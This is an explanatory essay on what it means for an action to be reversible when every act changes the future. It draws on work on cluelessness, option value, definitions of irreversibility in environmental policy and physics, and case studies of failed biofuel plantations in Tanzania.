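# What counts as a reversible action when every act alters the future

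## What does the advice to prefer reversible actions say?

The reversibility rule is the advice to prefer the action that is easier to undo, other things being equal. It is meant for people who have to choose before they know how the choice will turn out. It concerns the position they will be in if the action goes badly, and does not help them work out which outcome would be best.

The political scientist James C. Scott stated the advice plainly in *Seeing Like a State*, a 1998 book about large government schemes that went wrong: "Prefer interventions that can easily be undone if they turn out to be mistakes." Working Library's web page about the book quotes this line next to a companion rule, "Take small steps". Scott thought planners should presume that they cannot know the consequences of their actions in advance. They should make a small move, observe the results, and only then plan the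 next one. Small steps limit the damage done before planners see the results, and if the results are bad, a reversible step can still be undone.

The advice is to prefer reversible actions "other things equal", so ease of undoing is one consideration to weigh against others, and it settles the matter alone only when the options otherwise look about equally good. A surgeon who takes out an inflamed appendix does something no one can undo, and is right to do it because the likely alternative is much worse. Schubert and Garfinkel (2017) make the same allowance in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, where they say that a strategy much better than its rival may be worth adopting even if it can't be reversed.

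### Where people use the rule

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) says that when states face a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they should not put off cost-effective protection merely because the science is incomplete. Irreversibility can therefore be a reason to act early, and not only to hold back.

The U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), as worded in July 2025, requires a federal agency planning a major action with significant environmental effects to report "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" that the action would involve. Congress has since changed the law on these reviews again, through a bill that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). The introduced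 version of that bill, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), described the environmental statute as a procedure that mandates no particular outcome. On that reading, an agency must disclose an irreversible commitment but may still make it.

Charities hear similar advice. In the talk *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, which studies how to improve the lives of wild animals, recommended keeping the ability to undo interventions in nature, where even the direct effects are hard to estimate. One candidate was nicarbazin, a contraceptive for pigeons, which start breeding again a few days after the treatment stops. Eckerström Liedholm also gave a political reason: officials and the public are more likely to support a project if its backers show that they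 are not acting recklessly.

Schubert and Garfinkel wrote about effective altruism, a social movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. The movement could ally itself with a political party, grow large, or relax its standards of honesty. They argue that each of these steps is easier to take than to reverse. People may go on seeing a movement as partisan long after it has changed its mind about siding with a party, and a movement that has grown will struggle to shrink without serious damage.

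### Why a reversible mistake costs less

The reason for this advice is that people may be wrong about what is best and may learn more later. If they do learn more, a mistake they can correct will have done them less harm than one they can't.

Schubert and Garfinkel illustrate the point with a white cloth, which is easy to dye black but much harder to make white again. Suppose a customer will tell a tailor tomorrow whether a garment should be black or white. If the tailor leaves the cloth white today, either request will be easy to meet. If the tailor dyes it today and the customer asks for white, the tailor will have to strip out the dye or buy new cloth. Waiting avoids that risk but delays the dyeing by a day.

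Small changes to the story make the advantage disappear. The tailor gains nothing by waiting if the customer has already asked for black and will not reconsider, or if the customer will never say, since the tailor will still be guessing tomorrow. Schubert and Garfinkel conclude that reversibility does not help someone who is already certain or has no way of learning more. It helps in the many cases in between, where people are unsure now and expect to be less unsure later.

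A deadline can also be a reason not to wait. If the customer needs a black garment for a funeral this evening, leaving the cloth white is the worse choice, because dyeing it tomorrow would be too late. How much delay to accept depends on the odds and the sums involved.

Finally, being able to reverse an action helps only if someone makes use of that ability. A tailor gains nothing by leaving the cloth white if he never asks the customer what color they want. When an act has effects far into the future, the people who would have to undo it may not be the people who acted, and may want different things.

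### Option value, status quo, baseline and cluelessness

The tailor who leaves the cloth white keeps what economists call option value, the expected value of still having a choice later. Expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. The standard example, which Schubert and Garfinkel repeat, is Sequoia National Park in California. Someone who is not sure of ever visiting may still have reason to support a tax for the park's upkeep. If there is a one in ten chance that the person will want to go, and the trip would then be worth $200 more than it costs, having the choice is worth $20 today. Letting the park decay would destroy that value even if the person never went.

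The status quo is the existing state of affairs, which may itself be changing. As Schubert and Garfinkel described the effective altruism movement in 2017, its status quo was that it was small and had no party. In a harbour that is filling with silt, the status quo is that the water is getting shallower.

Judging whether a change has been reversed requires a baseline, which is the state or course of events against which people measure the change and its reversal. Suppose a harbour is five metres deep and loses ten centimetres a year to silt. The town builds a breakwater, which turns out to make no difference to the silt, and pulls it down after ten years, when the water is four metres deep. Whether the town has undone what it did depends on the baseline, because the harbour is a metre shallower than when building began but as deep as it would have been with no breakwater. Doing nothing also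 has effects, and US environmental law, in its 2025 wording, requires an agency that considers a "no action alternative" to analyse the environmental harm of not going ahead.

The last term, cluelessness, comes from moral philosophy and means having no adequate basis for judging whether an act's long-run effects are better or worse than those of its alternatives. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) uses the example of choosing between getting up early and sleeping in. The choice affects whom a person meets that day and what work gets done, which affects other people, who affect others in turn. Nobody can say whether getting up early will make the world better several centuries from now. Someone betting on a fair coin is less ignorant, because they know the odds. Cluelessness doesn't apply to every act, though. Thorstad and Mogensen think we can be reasonably certain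 that nuclear disarmament would change the future for the better.

Cluelessness gives the reversibility rule some of its appeal. Someone who cannot rank two acts by their distant results might still be able to rank them by how hard they are to undo, and choose on that basis. The 2026 essay *Reversibility choose the action that can be undone* proposes this. It was an entry in a competition about the work of Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues that people trying to do good impartially are not justified in preferring one act to another on the basis of consequences. In August 2026, the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, which gathered several dozen posts on DiGiovanni's argument, many of them attempts to answer it.

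### The road that reopens

Suppose a town council closes a main road for a day so a crew can shoot a film, then reopens it at midnight. By morning, traffic is back to normal. The decision seems as reversible as any public decision can be.

But thousands of people made different journeys that day. Some got home twenty minutes late. Some took a bus and got talking to a stranger, and others missed a meeting that would have led to a job or a marriage. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves shows how far the effects of a much smaller act can reach, using the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. The delay puts both people in slightly different places for the rest of their journeys, which speeds up or holds up others by a few seconds and changes who bumps into whom. Some of the people affected were going to conceive a child that day. A shift of a few seconds is very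 likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. Whatever that child does differently from the one who would otherwise have been born then follows in part from helping the old lady. Greaves expects the number of people whose identity depends on the act to grow with each generation.

If a pause at the kerb can change which children are conceived, so can closing a road. Reopening the road brings back the traffic, but not the meetings that would have taken place or the children who would have been born. The council can pay a shopkeeper for a lost day's trade, but it cannot find out which child would have been conceived had the road stayed open, let alone bring that child into existence. Closing the road again would only disturb another set of journeys.

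Leaving the road open would not have avoided the problem. Other people would have met and other children would have been born, and closing the road the next day could not have replaced those children with the ones the first closure would have produced. So if undoing an act means undoing all its consequences, neither choice is reversible, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one to the other, or to prefer either to paving over the last habitat of a species. The 2026 essay defines reversing an action in this way and admits that every action then looks irreversible in practice. The law professor Cass Sunstein makes a similar point in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), where he remarks that every loss is irreversible in one sense because time runs only one way.

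People can still tell reversible actions from irreversible ones without much effort. The essay gives the example of a glass at the edge of a table. A push in one direction tips it over on the tabletop, while a push in the other sends it to the floor, where it breaks. Standing a glass upright is easier than gluing it together, and people can see that without a theory of the distant future. The difference seems real, but it is hard to define because both pushes change the future permanently.

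The difficulty is worst for people who were drawn to the rule because of cluelessness, since they wanted protection against effects they could not foresee. Reopening the road restores the traffic, which the council could easily have foreseen, but leaves the unforeseen births as they are.

- What has to return before an act counts as undone? The flow of cars is one candidate and the shopkeepers' takings are another. Someone has to draw up the list, and give a reason for leaving things off it.
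- Who must be able to do the undoing, how soon and at what cost? The council can lift a barrier in minutes, while a driver who missed a funeral because of it can do nothing.
- Which baseline should people use, the world as it was before the act or the world as it would have become without it? And does doing nothing count as an act that may itself be hard to undo?
- How can anyone compare two choices when each closes some options and opens others?
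- How much is it worth giving up to keep a choice reversible, and does the answer change for someone who is clueless about the long run?
- Does a preference for what is easy to undo amount, in practice, to a preference for whatever already exists?

The same questions arise when much more is at stake than a day's traffic. Some people want to pause the development of the most capable AI models, and some want governments to regulate AI before its effects are clear. Developers also have to decide whether to publish a model's trained parameters, the numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. Which of these steps could people take back, and what would they have to restore to do so?

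## Can anything be undone if every act changes the future?

If a council closes a road and later reopens it, the traffic returns, but people have still missed meetings because of the closure. Whether the council has undone the closure therefore depends on what "undo" means. An act is strictly reversible if people can undo it so completely that the world carries on exactly as if nobody had acted. No act is strictly reversible, for the following reasons.

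1. An act is strictly reversible only if someone could later undo all of its consequences.
2. Acting takes time, and so does undoing. Whatever people would otherwise have done with that time is gone.
3. Small disturbances spread. An act that delays one person by a few seconds goes on to alter what many others do.
4. Some of those others are about to conceive a child, and a difference of seconds changes which child they conceive.
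5. Nobody can later create the particular child they would have conceived, or make it true that the child they did conceive never lived.
6. So no act is strictly reversible.

The passing of time alone is enough to reach this conclusion. Sunstein gives the example of a couple who take a holiday in Greece one July. They can fly home early, but they can't get that July back to spend on something else. Similarly, a couple who divorce have still spent years married. The steps about disturbances and conception add whole human lives to what nobody can put back, which makes the argument harder to dismiss than the point about time, which can sound like a quibble because everything people do uses up time.

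### How a small change spreads

Weather is a familiar example of how a small cause can have large effects. Greaves writes that a butterfly's wingbeat in Texas may cause a hurricane in Bangladesh, and that telling a white lie may do the same. James Lenman relied on the same idea in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), which much of the later debate tries to answer. Friederich's *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (2025) quotes Lenman's remark that some causal systems are "extremely sensitive to very small and localized variations".

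Killing someone who would have had children obviously changes who will exist. Greaves credits Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* with showing that acts with no apparent connection to having children also change who will exist. Philosophers call any act that does this "identity-affecting". The essay *Persons in Prospect* applies Parfit's point to saving energy. Suppose people in the twenty-second century run short of resources because we were wasteful. If we had turned down our thermostats and showered less, those people would never have existed, because their ancestors would have had different children.

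Lenman's best-known example is set in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC. A bandit named Richard has killed everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Shiller points out in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* that this is less unusual than it seems. The number of places in a family tree doubles with each generation back, so a hundred generations ago Hitler's had far more places than there were people alive to fill them. Most people of Angie's time who have any descendants in the twentieth century would therefore have Hitler among them.

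Suppose Richard had regretted his mercy and come back a year later to kill Angie. That would not have restored the world in which she died in the raid, because she would have spent a year meeting people, eating their food and taking up their time, which would already have changed their lives.

Lenman used such cases against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his argument. If an act's actual consequences make it right, and we can know almost none of them, then we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. We can tell, so consequentialism is false. Many philosophers dispute this argument, but the case against strict reversibility does not depend on it. That case requires only that an act's effects spread beyond anyone's power to undo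 them, whether or not those effects are good or can be known.

### Doing nothing fails the same test

Acting as little as possible also changes the future. Greaves's list of things that could cause a hurricane includes refraining from the white lie and not moving one's hand. When a person stays at home, other people's journeys go differently because that person isn't on the street.

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The paralysis argument* that ordinary moral rules against doing harm, together with plausible assumptions about the long-run effects of everyday acts, imply that we should try to do as little as possible. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper describes the extreme case, a person who freezes in place until they starve. Whether or not that person is responsible for what happens in the far future, they have changed it, since relatives grieve and someone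 else takes over their job.

Waiting is no more reversible than acting. Tomlin (2022) discusses a couple who can have a child now, with a serious health problem but a life worth living, or wait and have a child without the problem. If they wait, they will have a different child and the first will never exist, so they have not just delayed the same child's birth. Waiting to learn more has the same drawback. Thorstad and Mogensen note that gathering evidence is itself an action, and that we are as clueless about its long-run effects as about those of most other actions.

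On the strict reading, no option is reversible, so the reversibility rule cannot rank them. We also can't rank options by how close they come to being strictly reversible, because we would have to compare how much of the future each one permanently alters. Each option changes who exists in every later generation, and nobody can tell which one changes more.

### Perhaps the effects die away

In Greaves's case of the old lady, the changes in who is born multiply with each generation, which counts against the objection that most effects fade. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared effects to the ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, which soon become too small to matter.

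Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to answer another suggestion, that the good and bad effects cancel out. If a gambler wins or loses £1 on each toss of a fair coin, the expected distance from the starting sum grows with the square root of the number of tosses, reaching about £80 after 10,000 tosses. Wins and losses largely offset each other, but the gap between them still tends to widen. Even if the effects did cancel out, the act would not be strictly reversible, since the people who exist because of it would still be different people from those they replaced, even if they did exactly as much good.

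Shiller has a better version of the objection, which relies on chance. Suppose one coin lands heads 98% of the time and another lands tails 98% of the time. Someone starts with the first coin, switches to the second when a toss lands tails, and switches back when a toss lands heads. The chance of heads on the hundredth toss is a little under 51%. If they had started with the second coin, it would have been a little over 49%. The choice of starting coin almost completely settles the first toss but hardly affects the odds on the hundredth.

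Shiller thinks that if some events are genuinely a matter of chance, sparing Angie may have changed the odds that Hitler would be born without changing the odds that Europe would have a genocidal dictator in the twentieth century. Shiller admits that this depends on unsettled physics. It also applies only to routine acts, since some acts clearly do set the world on a lasting course.

Even if Shiller is right, acts are still not strictly reversible, because the futures differ in their details. But Shiller's distinction between fine and coarse descriptions of the world is useful here. Suppose someone puts down a cold drink without a coaster, and this eventually moves billions of tons of dust but makes no difference to politics. The act has had enormous effects under a fine physical description of the world, but none under a coarse political one. So whether an effect lasts, and whether anyone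 can undo it, depends partly on how people describe the world.

### What people mean by "irreversible"

People who call an action irreversible rarely have strict reversibility in mind, but they often don't explain what they mean instead. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) examined 91 scientific articles that made substantial use of these words and found that about three quarters gave no explicit definition.

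In *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), Manson distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks what each applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. In thermodynamics, a process is irreversible if it increases the total entropy of a system and its surroundings, as when hot and cold water mix. Doctors call damage irreversible when neither the body nor any treatment can repair it. This medical sense assumes a standard of healthy functioning, which the thermodynamic sense doesn't need. For economists, an irreversible investment is one whose cost the investor can't recover. Sunstein's examples include money spent on advertising, and office equipment that sells second-hand for much less than it cost. Opening a bank account is reversible in this sense.

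An act can be irreversible in one of these senses but not in another. Mixing hot and cold water increases entropy, but a kettle and a refrigerator can produce hot and cold water again. A failed advertising campaign may have no lasting effect except on the firm's finances.

In environmental policy, Sunstein distinguishes two concerns that people tend to confuse. One is the loss of flexibility, or option value. Sunstein calls the extra amount people are willing to pay to avoid this loss an "irreversibility premium". The other is the loss of something qualitatively distinctive, such as a species or a wild river. An artificial channel could replace the river, but people who valued the river for its origins and history would not accept the channel as the same thing.

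These concerns lead to different advice. Suppose a town is deciding whether to fell a 900-year-old yew to widen a road, and will learn nothing more about the tree or the traffic. Keeping the choice open has no value, but felling the yew would still destroy something that no money or new tree could replace. Now suppose a printing firm is considering buying a press while it waits to hear about a large contract. It has a reason to delay because it would lose money if it had to resell the press, though nothing unique is at stake. People concerned about flexibility would calculate how much to pay for delay. Sunstein says that concern about distinctive losses doesn't lead to any particular policy. It means recognising what kind of thing would be lost, and people may still decide to give it up.

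Neither concern is a reason to avoid every permanent change. Sunstein remarks that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody thinks wisdom teeth need special protection.

*Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics* (Humphrey 2001) describes a puzzle that affects any use of the word "irreversible". Every change is irreversible in the sense that it takes time and time does not run backwards. But if "irreversible" means that the effects can never be undone, no change qualifies, because someone with enough time, energy and resources could in principle undo them. Under either meaning, the word does not distinguish some changes from others.

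A useful definition of a reversible action has to say what must return, because every change looks irreversible if everything must return, including the date. It also has to say how much effort people may spend, because no change looks irreversible if effort is unlimited. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, considers the objection that the notion of irreversibility is empty because all processes are irreversible, and holds that a sensible conception can avoid it.

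### A definition that leaves some differences out

The first step is to choose a description of the world that ignores some differences. For the road, this might be the number of vehicles per hour on each street in the town, to the nearest 5%. Two mornings with the same counts are then the same for this purpose, even if different people are driving.

The definition must next name who would do the restoring. It also needs T, a time limit. Buhr and colleagues report that influential studies of climate tipping points use a "political time horizon" of less than a century and an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A glacier that would take 500 years to grow back is lost on the political horizon but recoverable on the ethical one. The definition also needs a budget, B, to deal with the half of Humphrey's puzzle that allows unlimited resources. Finally, because attempts at restoration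 can fail, it needs a minimum probability of success, p.

Together these give a definition of relative reversibility:

*An act is reversible, relative to a chosen description, if a named party could follow some plan that has at least probability p of making the world match its baseline on that description, within time T and at a cost of no more than B.*

Let f(w) be the chosen description of a world w, and let b be the baseline. The party needs a plan that, with probability at least p, makes f(w) = f(b) by time T using at most B in resources. Strict reversibility is the special case in which f leaves nothing out, so w must be identical to b. Choosing the baseline raises separate problems.

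Suppose the council sets T at noon the next day, B at £2,000 and p at 95%, and takes an ordinary weekday as its baseline. If the description covers only traffic counts, the closure is very likely reversible, because a crew can remove the barriers overnight for less than £2,000. If it also covers the shopkeepers' takings for the week, £2,000 may be too little, though £40,000 might be enough. If it includes whether any driver missed a funeral, or which children people conceived that night, no budget is large enough.

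The council could also be wrong. Drivers may have found a short cut past a school during the closure and kept using it. Anyone who counted cars at noon would then find fewer on the main road than before the closure and more on the side street. The strict definition makes such a check pointless, because no act can meet it.

### The same choice in physics

Physicists have to make a similar choice when they say whether a process is reversible. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many arrangements of a system's molecules fit the quantities someone is tracking, such as temperature and pressure. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that a system's entropy therefore depends on which quantities someone chooses to track.

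Jaynes discussed the point in *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992). Suppose a box has a partition down the middle and the same gas on both sides, at the same temperature and pressure. Someone takes out the partition, waits, and puts it back. Many molecules have changed sides, and nobody could ever sort them out again. But the temperature, pressure and amount of gas on each side are the same as before, so the entropy has not risen and physicists count the process as reversible. If the two sides held different gases, they would mix, and separating them again would take work. The mixing would raise the entropy by Nk ln 2, where N is the total number of molecules and k is Boltzmann's constant.

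Jaynes then imagined that argon comes in two varieties that nobody can yet tell apart. A chemist who lets them mix records no increase in entropy. Later, someone discovers a substance that dissolves only one of them. A chemist who has this substance can tell the varieties apart and says that the entropy did increase. The first chemist made no mistake, since every prediction about experiments possible at the time was correct.

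The drivers in the town are like the molecules, and the traffic counts are like the pressure. The traffic can go back to normal even though nobody could put every driver back on the journey they would have made. Jaynes's argument also shows that a result can depend on a choice without being a matter of opinion. Once the chemists agree on which quantities to track, they will calculate the same change in entropy.

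The comparison is limited, though, because the council cannot use an experiment to decide whether the shopkeepers' takings belong on its list. Physicists choose their quantities according to what they can measure and control, and they can find out by experiment that they have left out one that matters.

### Whoever writes the list decides what matters

The main objection to this definition is that people can get whatever verdict they like by changing the list of features that reversibility depends on. A developer who wants to clear an ancient wood could promise to plant saplings afterwards, and call the clearance reversible because trees will cover the same area. An opponent could list every beetle in the wood and call the removal of a single log irreversible. On this view, people first judge what is valuable, and the word "reversible" only makes that judgment sound technical.

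Much of this is true. The definition doesn't supply any values, so people who use it have to bring their own. But it makes them state their choice, which lets others argue with it. The developer has to say "hectares under trees", and a neighbour can reply that the age of the trees should count as well. If the developer had only said that the clearance was reversible, the neighbour would have had to guess what the claim left out. Buhr and colleagues recommend explicit definitions partly because calling a change reversible or irreversible may affect how much people are willing to pay to prevent it.

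A powerful party can state its list and still choose one that suits it. It helps if people settle the list before they know which option it favours, and use the same list for every option. They can also try several lists. If one option is easier to undo on every list that anyone seriously proposes, they don't need to agree on which list is right. If the answer changes from list to list, they at least know what they disagree about.

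There can also be good reasons to leave something out, even something as important as which children come to exist. Friederich distinguishes causes that would have had their effect in many different circumstances from causes that depended on everything else being exactly as it was. Flicking a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather. Closing a road may lead to a particular child's birth, but only in combination with events such as a late bus and a dropped set of keys, and Friederich thinks it arbitrary to single out any one of them as the cause.

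Greaves also argues that we have no more reason to expect a tyrant to be born if the council closes the road than if it leaves the road open. If a tyrant's birth is equally likely either way, the possibility doesn't affect which option has the higher expected value. The council can therefore leave the identities of future children off its list without claiming that those children are unimportant.

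That reason holds only where the evidence is balanced. Greaves does not extend it to programmes that save children's lives, for example, because these may affect population size, for better or worse, in ways that people have some grounds to predict. A government considering such a programme could ignore which people will be born but would need to consider how many.

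## Reversible for whom, how soon and at what cost?

Given a time limit, a budget and a minimum chance of success, an act is either relatively reversible or not, but a small change to one of those limits can change the answer. If restoring the traffic costs £2,100 and the budget is £2,000, the road closure counts as irreversible, though nobody would call it permanent because of a £100 shortfall. It is usually more useful to know how hard an act is to undo and who would have to undo it.

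### Degrees of reversibility

*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". Suppose a town takes down an old stone bridge and later builds a steel one in the same place. If the bridge's function is to let people cross the river, the town has reversed the demolition.

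On this account reversibility comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity and preclusion to irreversibility, which is absolute. A town that closes its bridge with a barrier is still flexible. If it knocks the bridge down, it will need years and a large loan to replace it, which is closer to rigidity. If it then lets people build houses on both approaches, it has largely precluded a bridge at that spot.

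Verbruggen uses three variables to describe how reversible something is: how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the act, and how substitutable the lost thing is. Substitutability depends on how much people value a thing's identity relative to its function. A steel bridge can replace a stone one for someone who only wants to cross the river, but not for someone who loved the old bridge because medieval masons built it. Once people have decided what they would accept as a substitute, they can measure how revocable the act is by the cost of revoking it, which changes over time. Rebuilding the stone bridge may stay fairly cheap while the town keeps the stones in a yard, and become far more expensive once it sells them.

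Schubert and Garfinkel use a simpler measure in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*. They define the reversibility of leaving state A for state B as the reciprocal of the direct cost of returning to A:

*reversibility of going from A to B = 1 / (direct cost of going from B back to A)*

A change that costs $1,000 to undo is therefore a thousand times as reversible as one that costs $1 million. If a change cannot be undone, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero.

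The direct cost excludes what people give up by going back. If someone had built over Sequoia National Park, the direct cost of making it wild again would include demolishing the buildings, replanting trees and bringing in animals, but not the lost taxes from the displaced businesses. It makes sense to leave such losses out, because otherwise a change would look less reversible the better it turned out. A city that makes its buses free can start charging again next month, however much passengers have come to like not paying.

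The reversal cost of an act, in this sense, is what it takes to restore the chosen features, excluding the benefits people give up by going back. Mielniczuk and Pi (2016), in *Reversal Costs*, also use the term for the cost of undoing a decision, and think such costs lie in the background of all decision-making. Economists have often used a cruder division. Immordino (2005) notes in *Uncertainty and the Cost of Reversal* that the standard theory counts a position as irreversible if going back would be technically or economically impossible, although in practice people can reverse many positions at a price they can afford.

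Schubert and Garfinkel offer their measure for use in snap judgements, and it works well for that. But a single cost figure leaves out how long it takes to return to the earlier state. Planting a thousand redwood seedlings is cheap, but they need centuries to grow. The figure also leaves out the chance that the attempt will fail, which Schubert and Garfinkel treat as part of a separate consideration, uncertainty about reversibility. It doesn't show who has to pay, or what people go through while they wait.

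### Effects that fade by themselves

In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the EA Forum, MichaelA (2023) separates effects that fade on their own once people stop sustaining them from effects that someone has to reverse actively. How reversible an act is depends on how much of its effect would disappear in one of these two ways.

The post's example is a campaign to make politicians pay attention to some issue. The campaigners think it has a 60% chance of being a good idea, a 20% chance of making no real difference and a 20% chance of being a bad idea. Later they conclude that it was a bad idea and stop. Other priorities may then push the issue off the agenda again. Or politicians may keep paying attention, but would have noticed the issue by then anyway, so the campaign only made them notice it sooner. The campaigners could also try to undo their work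 by telling the people they persuaded why they have changed their minds.

MichaelA expects fading to matter more than active reversal, because the examples of active reversal that came to mind seemed either hard to do on a large scale or to require something like misleading people. That may be right about public attention, but it is an impression from a quickly written post, and it doesn't apply to things like buildings, which stay up until someone demolishes them.

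An effect can also fade too late. Suppose the extra attention halves every year, so that an eighth of it is left after three years. If politicians pass a bad law in the first year, it will stay in force after their interest fades, unless someone gets it repealed.

### How soon is soon enough?

Some definitions of irreversibility in climate science count only natural recovery, which makes the time limit especially important. Buhr and colleagues quote two from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The glossary of its fifth assessment report defines a change as irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. The glossary of the sixth defines it as irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest".

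Suppose a landowner fells a wood in a week and it takes sixty years to grow back. Under the older wording, the felling is irreversible because sixty years is far longer than a week. Under the newer wording, it is irreversible for someone concerned with the next decade, but not for someone concerned with the next three centuries.

Readers often can't tell which meaning scientists have in mind, since most of the 91 articles that Buhr and colleagues studied gave no definition. The team searched three databases for research on human-caused environmental change and found 14,705 records, not counting duplicates. With the help of sorting software, they screened 4,905 by hand, then checked the full text of 996. They kept 91 for close study because irreversibility or reversibility was key to the argument, the reasons for the research or the results. Of these, 50 used one of the concepts as a main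 criterion or category. Another 319 articles used the words only in passing, and more than a third of those contained a warning.

The reviewers found a categorical sense of "irreversible", in which no return is possible at all, as with extinction, as well as the sense that is relative to a timescale. They could match most of the 91 articles to a timescale of decades, centuries or millennia, but almost a fifth gave none or an unclear one. These figures cover only natural-science articles that use these particular words, because the team left out work focused on human well-being and did not search for synonyms such as "irretrievable". The problem also arises outside environmental science. *Approaching irreversibility in global nuclear politics* describes how people working on disarmament have used "irreversibility" in different and sometimes conflicting ways.

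### Stopping an activity and undoing its results

People who call a project reversible may mean only that they could stop it. In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, a doctoral thesis based partly on the history of nuclear power in India, France and the United States, Bergen (2017) sets two conditions for a technology to be reversible. A society must be able to stop developing and deploying it, and to undo its undesirable outcomes, whether material, institutional or symbolic.

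A country can meet one condition and fail the other. If it shuts down all its reactors, it will still have waste that needs managing for 5,000 to 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle. Another country might be able to dig up every canister it has buried but be unable to stop producing more waste, because its factories and hospitals depend on electricity from its reactors.

Planners of waste repositories use "reversibility" to mean the possibility of changing decisions made while building and filling a repository, and "retrievability" to mean the possibility of getting the waste out again. Bergen considers both terms too narrow. Being able to revise the plan for one repository does not mean that a country could abandon that repository or give up the technology altogether.

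Stopping tends to get harder with time. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described a dilemma that Bergen takes up. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but know little about its effects. By the time they know more, other things have come to depend on it. Nuclear power is especially prone to this because it needs huge plants, heavy investment, long construction times and complex infrastructure. Centralised decisions and concentrated expertise can also produce a strong coalition for continuing. A choice is locked in when it has become very costly or impossible to change.

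Lock-in makes stopping difficult, but a project that stops easily can also leave lasting damage. Two biofuel companies in Tanzania went bankrupt within a few years of starting work, and local people could not return to their previous way of life.

### Two plantations in Tanzania

In *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, Pols and Romijn (2017) examine these projects and argue that a change is always reversible or irreversible for someone, depending on the capacities, values and resources of the people it affects. For a farming community that is losing its soil, what matters is whether the community itself could get the soil back within a human timescale. It doesn't help them that soil will form again on a geological timescale, or that someone with enough money could replace it.

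In Kisarawe District, near Dar es Salaam, most people lived by farming poor land. Sun Biofuels, a British company, negotiated a 99-year lease on close to 2,000 hectares to grow jatropha, a shrub with oily seeds. The company destroyed a swamp that had given villagers water in the dry months. Fetching water had taken them 15 to 30 minutes, but afterwards they had to walk up to 10 kilometres. They could not afford the heavy machinery to dig the swamp out again. The plantation also took in an ancestral graveyard, which Sun forbade people to visit. Some years later, charities and journalists helped to win back some access.

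District officials had falsified papers stating that the villagers agreed to the transfer. The central government eventually helped arrange compensation, but it could not undo the transfer. Sun also promised verbally to improve public services, such as the maternity clinic's equipment, but did not do so. Even if it had, a clinic would not have replaced land where people gather food and keep bees. Five years after the plantation started, Sun went bankrupt. A new investor planned a livestock ranch that would employ few local people.

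The other company, Bioshape, was Dutch and worked in Kilwa, a remote coastal area. Villagers said its staff were always polite. The villagers gave up about 34,500 hectares that both they and the company believed were not in use. The compensation for 99 years was $12 a hectare, but the district government kept 60% of it, leaving $4.80 for the villages. Some villages said they never received any money. Bioshape cleared forest where people had hunted and gathered firewood and medicinal plants.

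The villagers had also not understood that they were giving up their land rights for good. After the bankruptcy they could use the land informally again, but the state now owned it and could give it to another investor without asking them. Tanzania had no legal procedure for turning state land back into village land. When Pols and Romijn wrote, a land rights group had been trying without success for several years to change this through the High Court in Dar es Salaam.

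The companies' people could move on much more easily than the villagers. Bioshape's wealthy investors had their debts forgiven in the Dutch bankruptcy proceedings and went into other businesses, and its foreign managers found new jobs before the bankruptcy took effect.

Pols and Romijn score each harm from 1 to 3 on duration, revoking costs and substitutability, the variables Verbruggen uses. A 1 for revoking costs means the community could manage without help, a 2 means it would need some outside help, and a 3 means it could not in practice afford the cost. They give the loss of the swamp a 3 on all three. The loss of the land and of access to the graves also gets a 3 for duration and substitutability, but a 2 for revoking costs, because outside pressure had restored some access.

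Pols and Romijn admit that the scores involve judgement. They chose these projects because the companies left quickly while the effects remained, so the cases can't show how often this happens. But the cases do show that a company's departure is poor evidence that local people can go back to their old lives.

Harm of this kind can make later harm harder to undo. A village that has lost its savings may be unable to repair a broken well, even though it could easily have repaired the same damage a year earlier.

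### One land sale, two answers

In a hypothetical case, a village sells 400 hectares to a farming company for $100,000. The company drains a marsh on the land that held water through the dry season, then plants a crop, which fails. After two years it sells the land to a rancher for the same price. By then the villagers have spent their payment on food and on bringing in water, and they want the land back.

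| | Company | Village |
|---|---|---|
| What has to return | The purchase money | The land and the marsh |
| Reversal cost | $8,000 in fees | $100,000 for the land and $150,000 to restore the marsh |
| Money available | $20 million in the bank | $10,000 a year in savings |
| Time needed | Three months | 25 years of saving, if the rancher agrees to sell |

The company has lost what it spent on the crop, but it has undone the purchase for $8,000. If the time limit is five years, the village could save $50,000, a fifth of what it needs, so the sale is irreversible for the village within that limit unless someone else pays.

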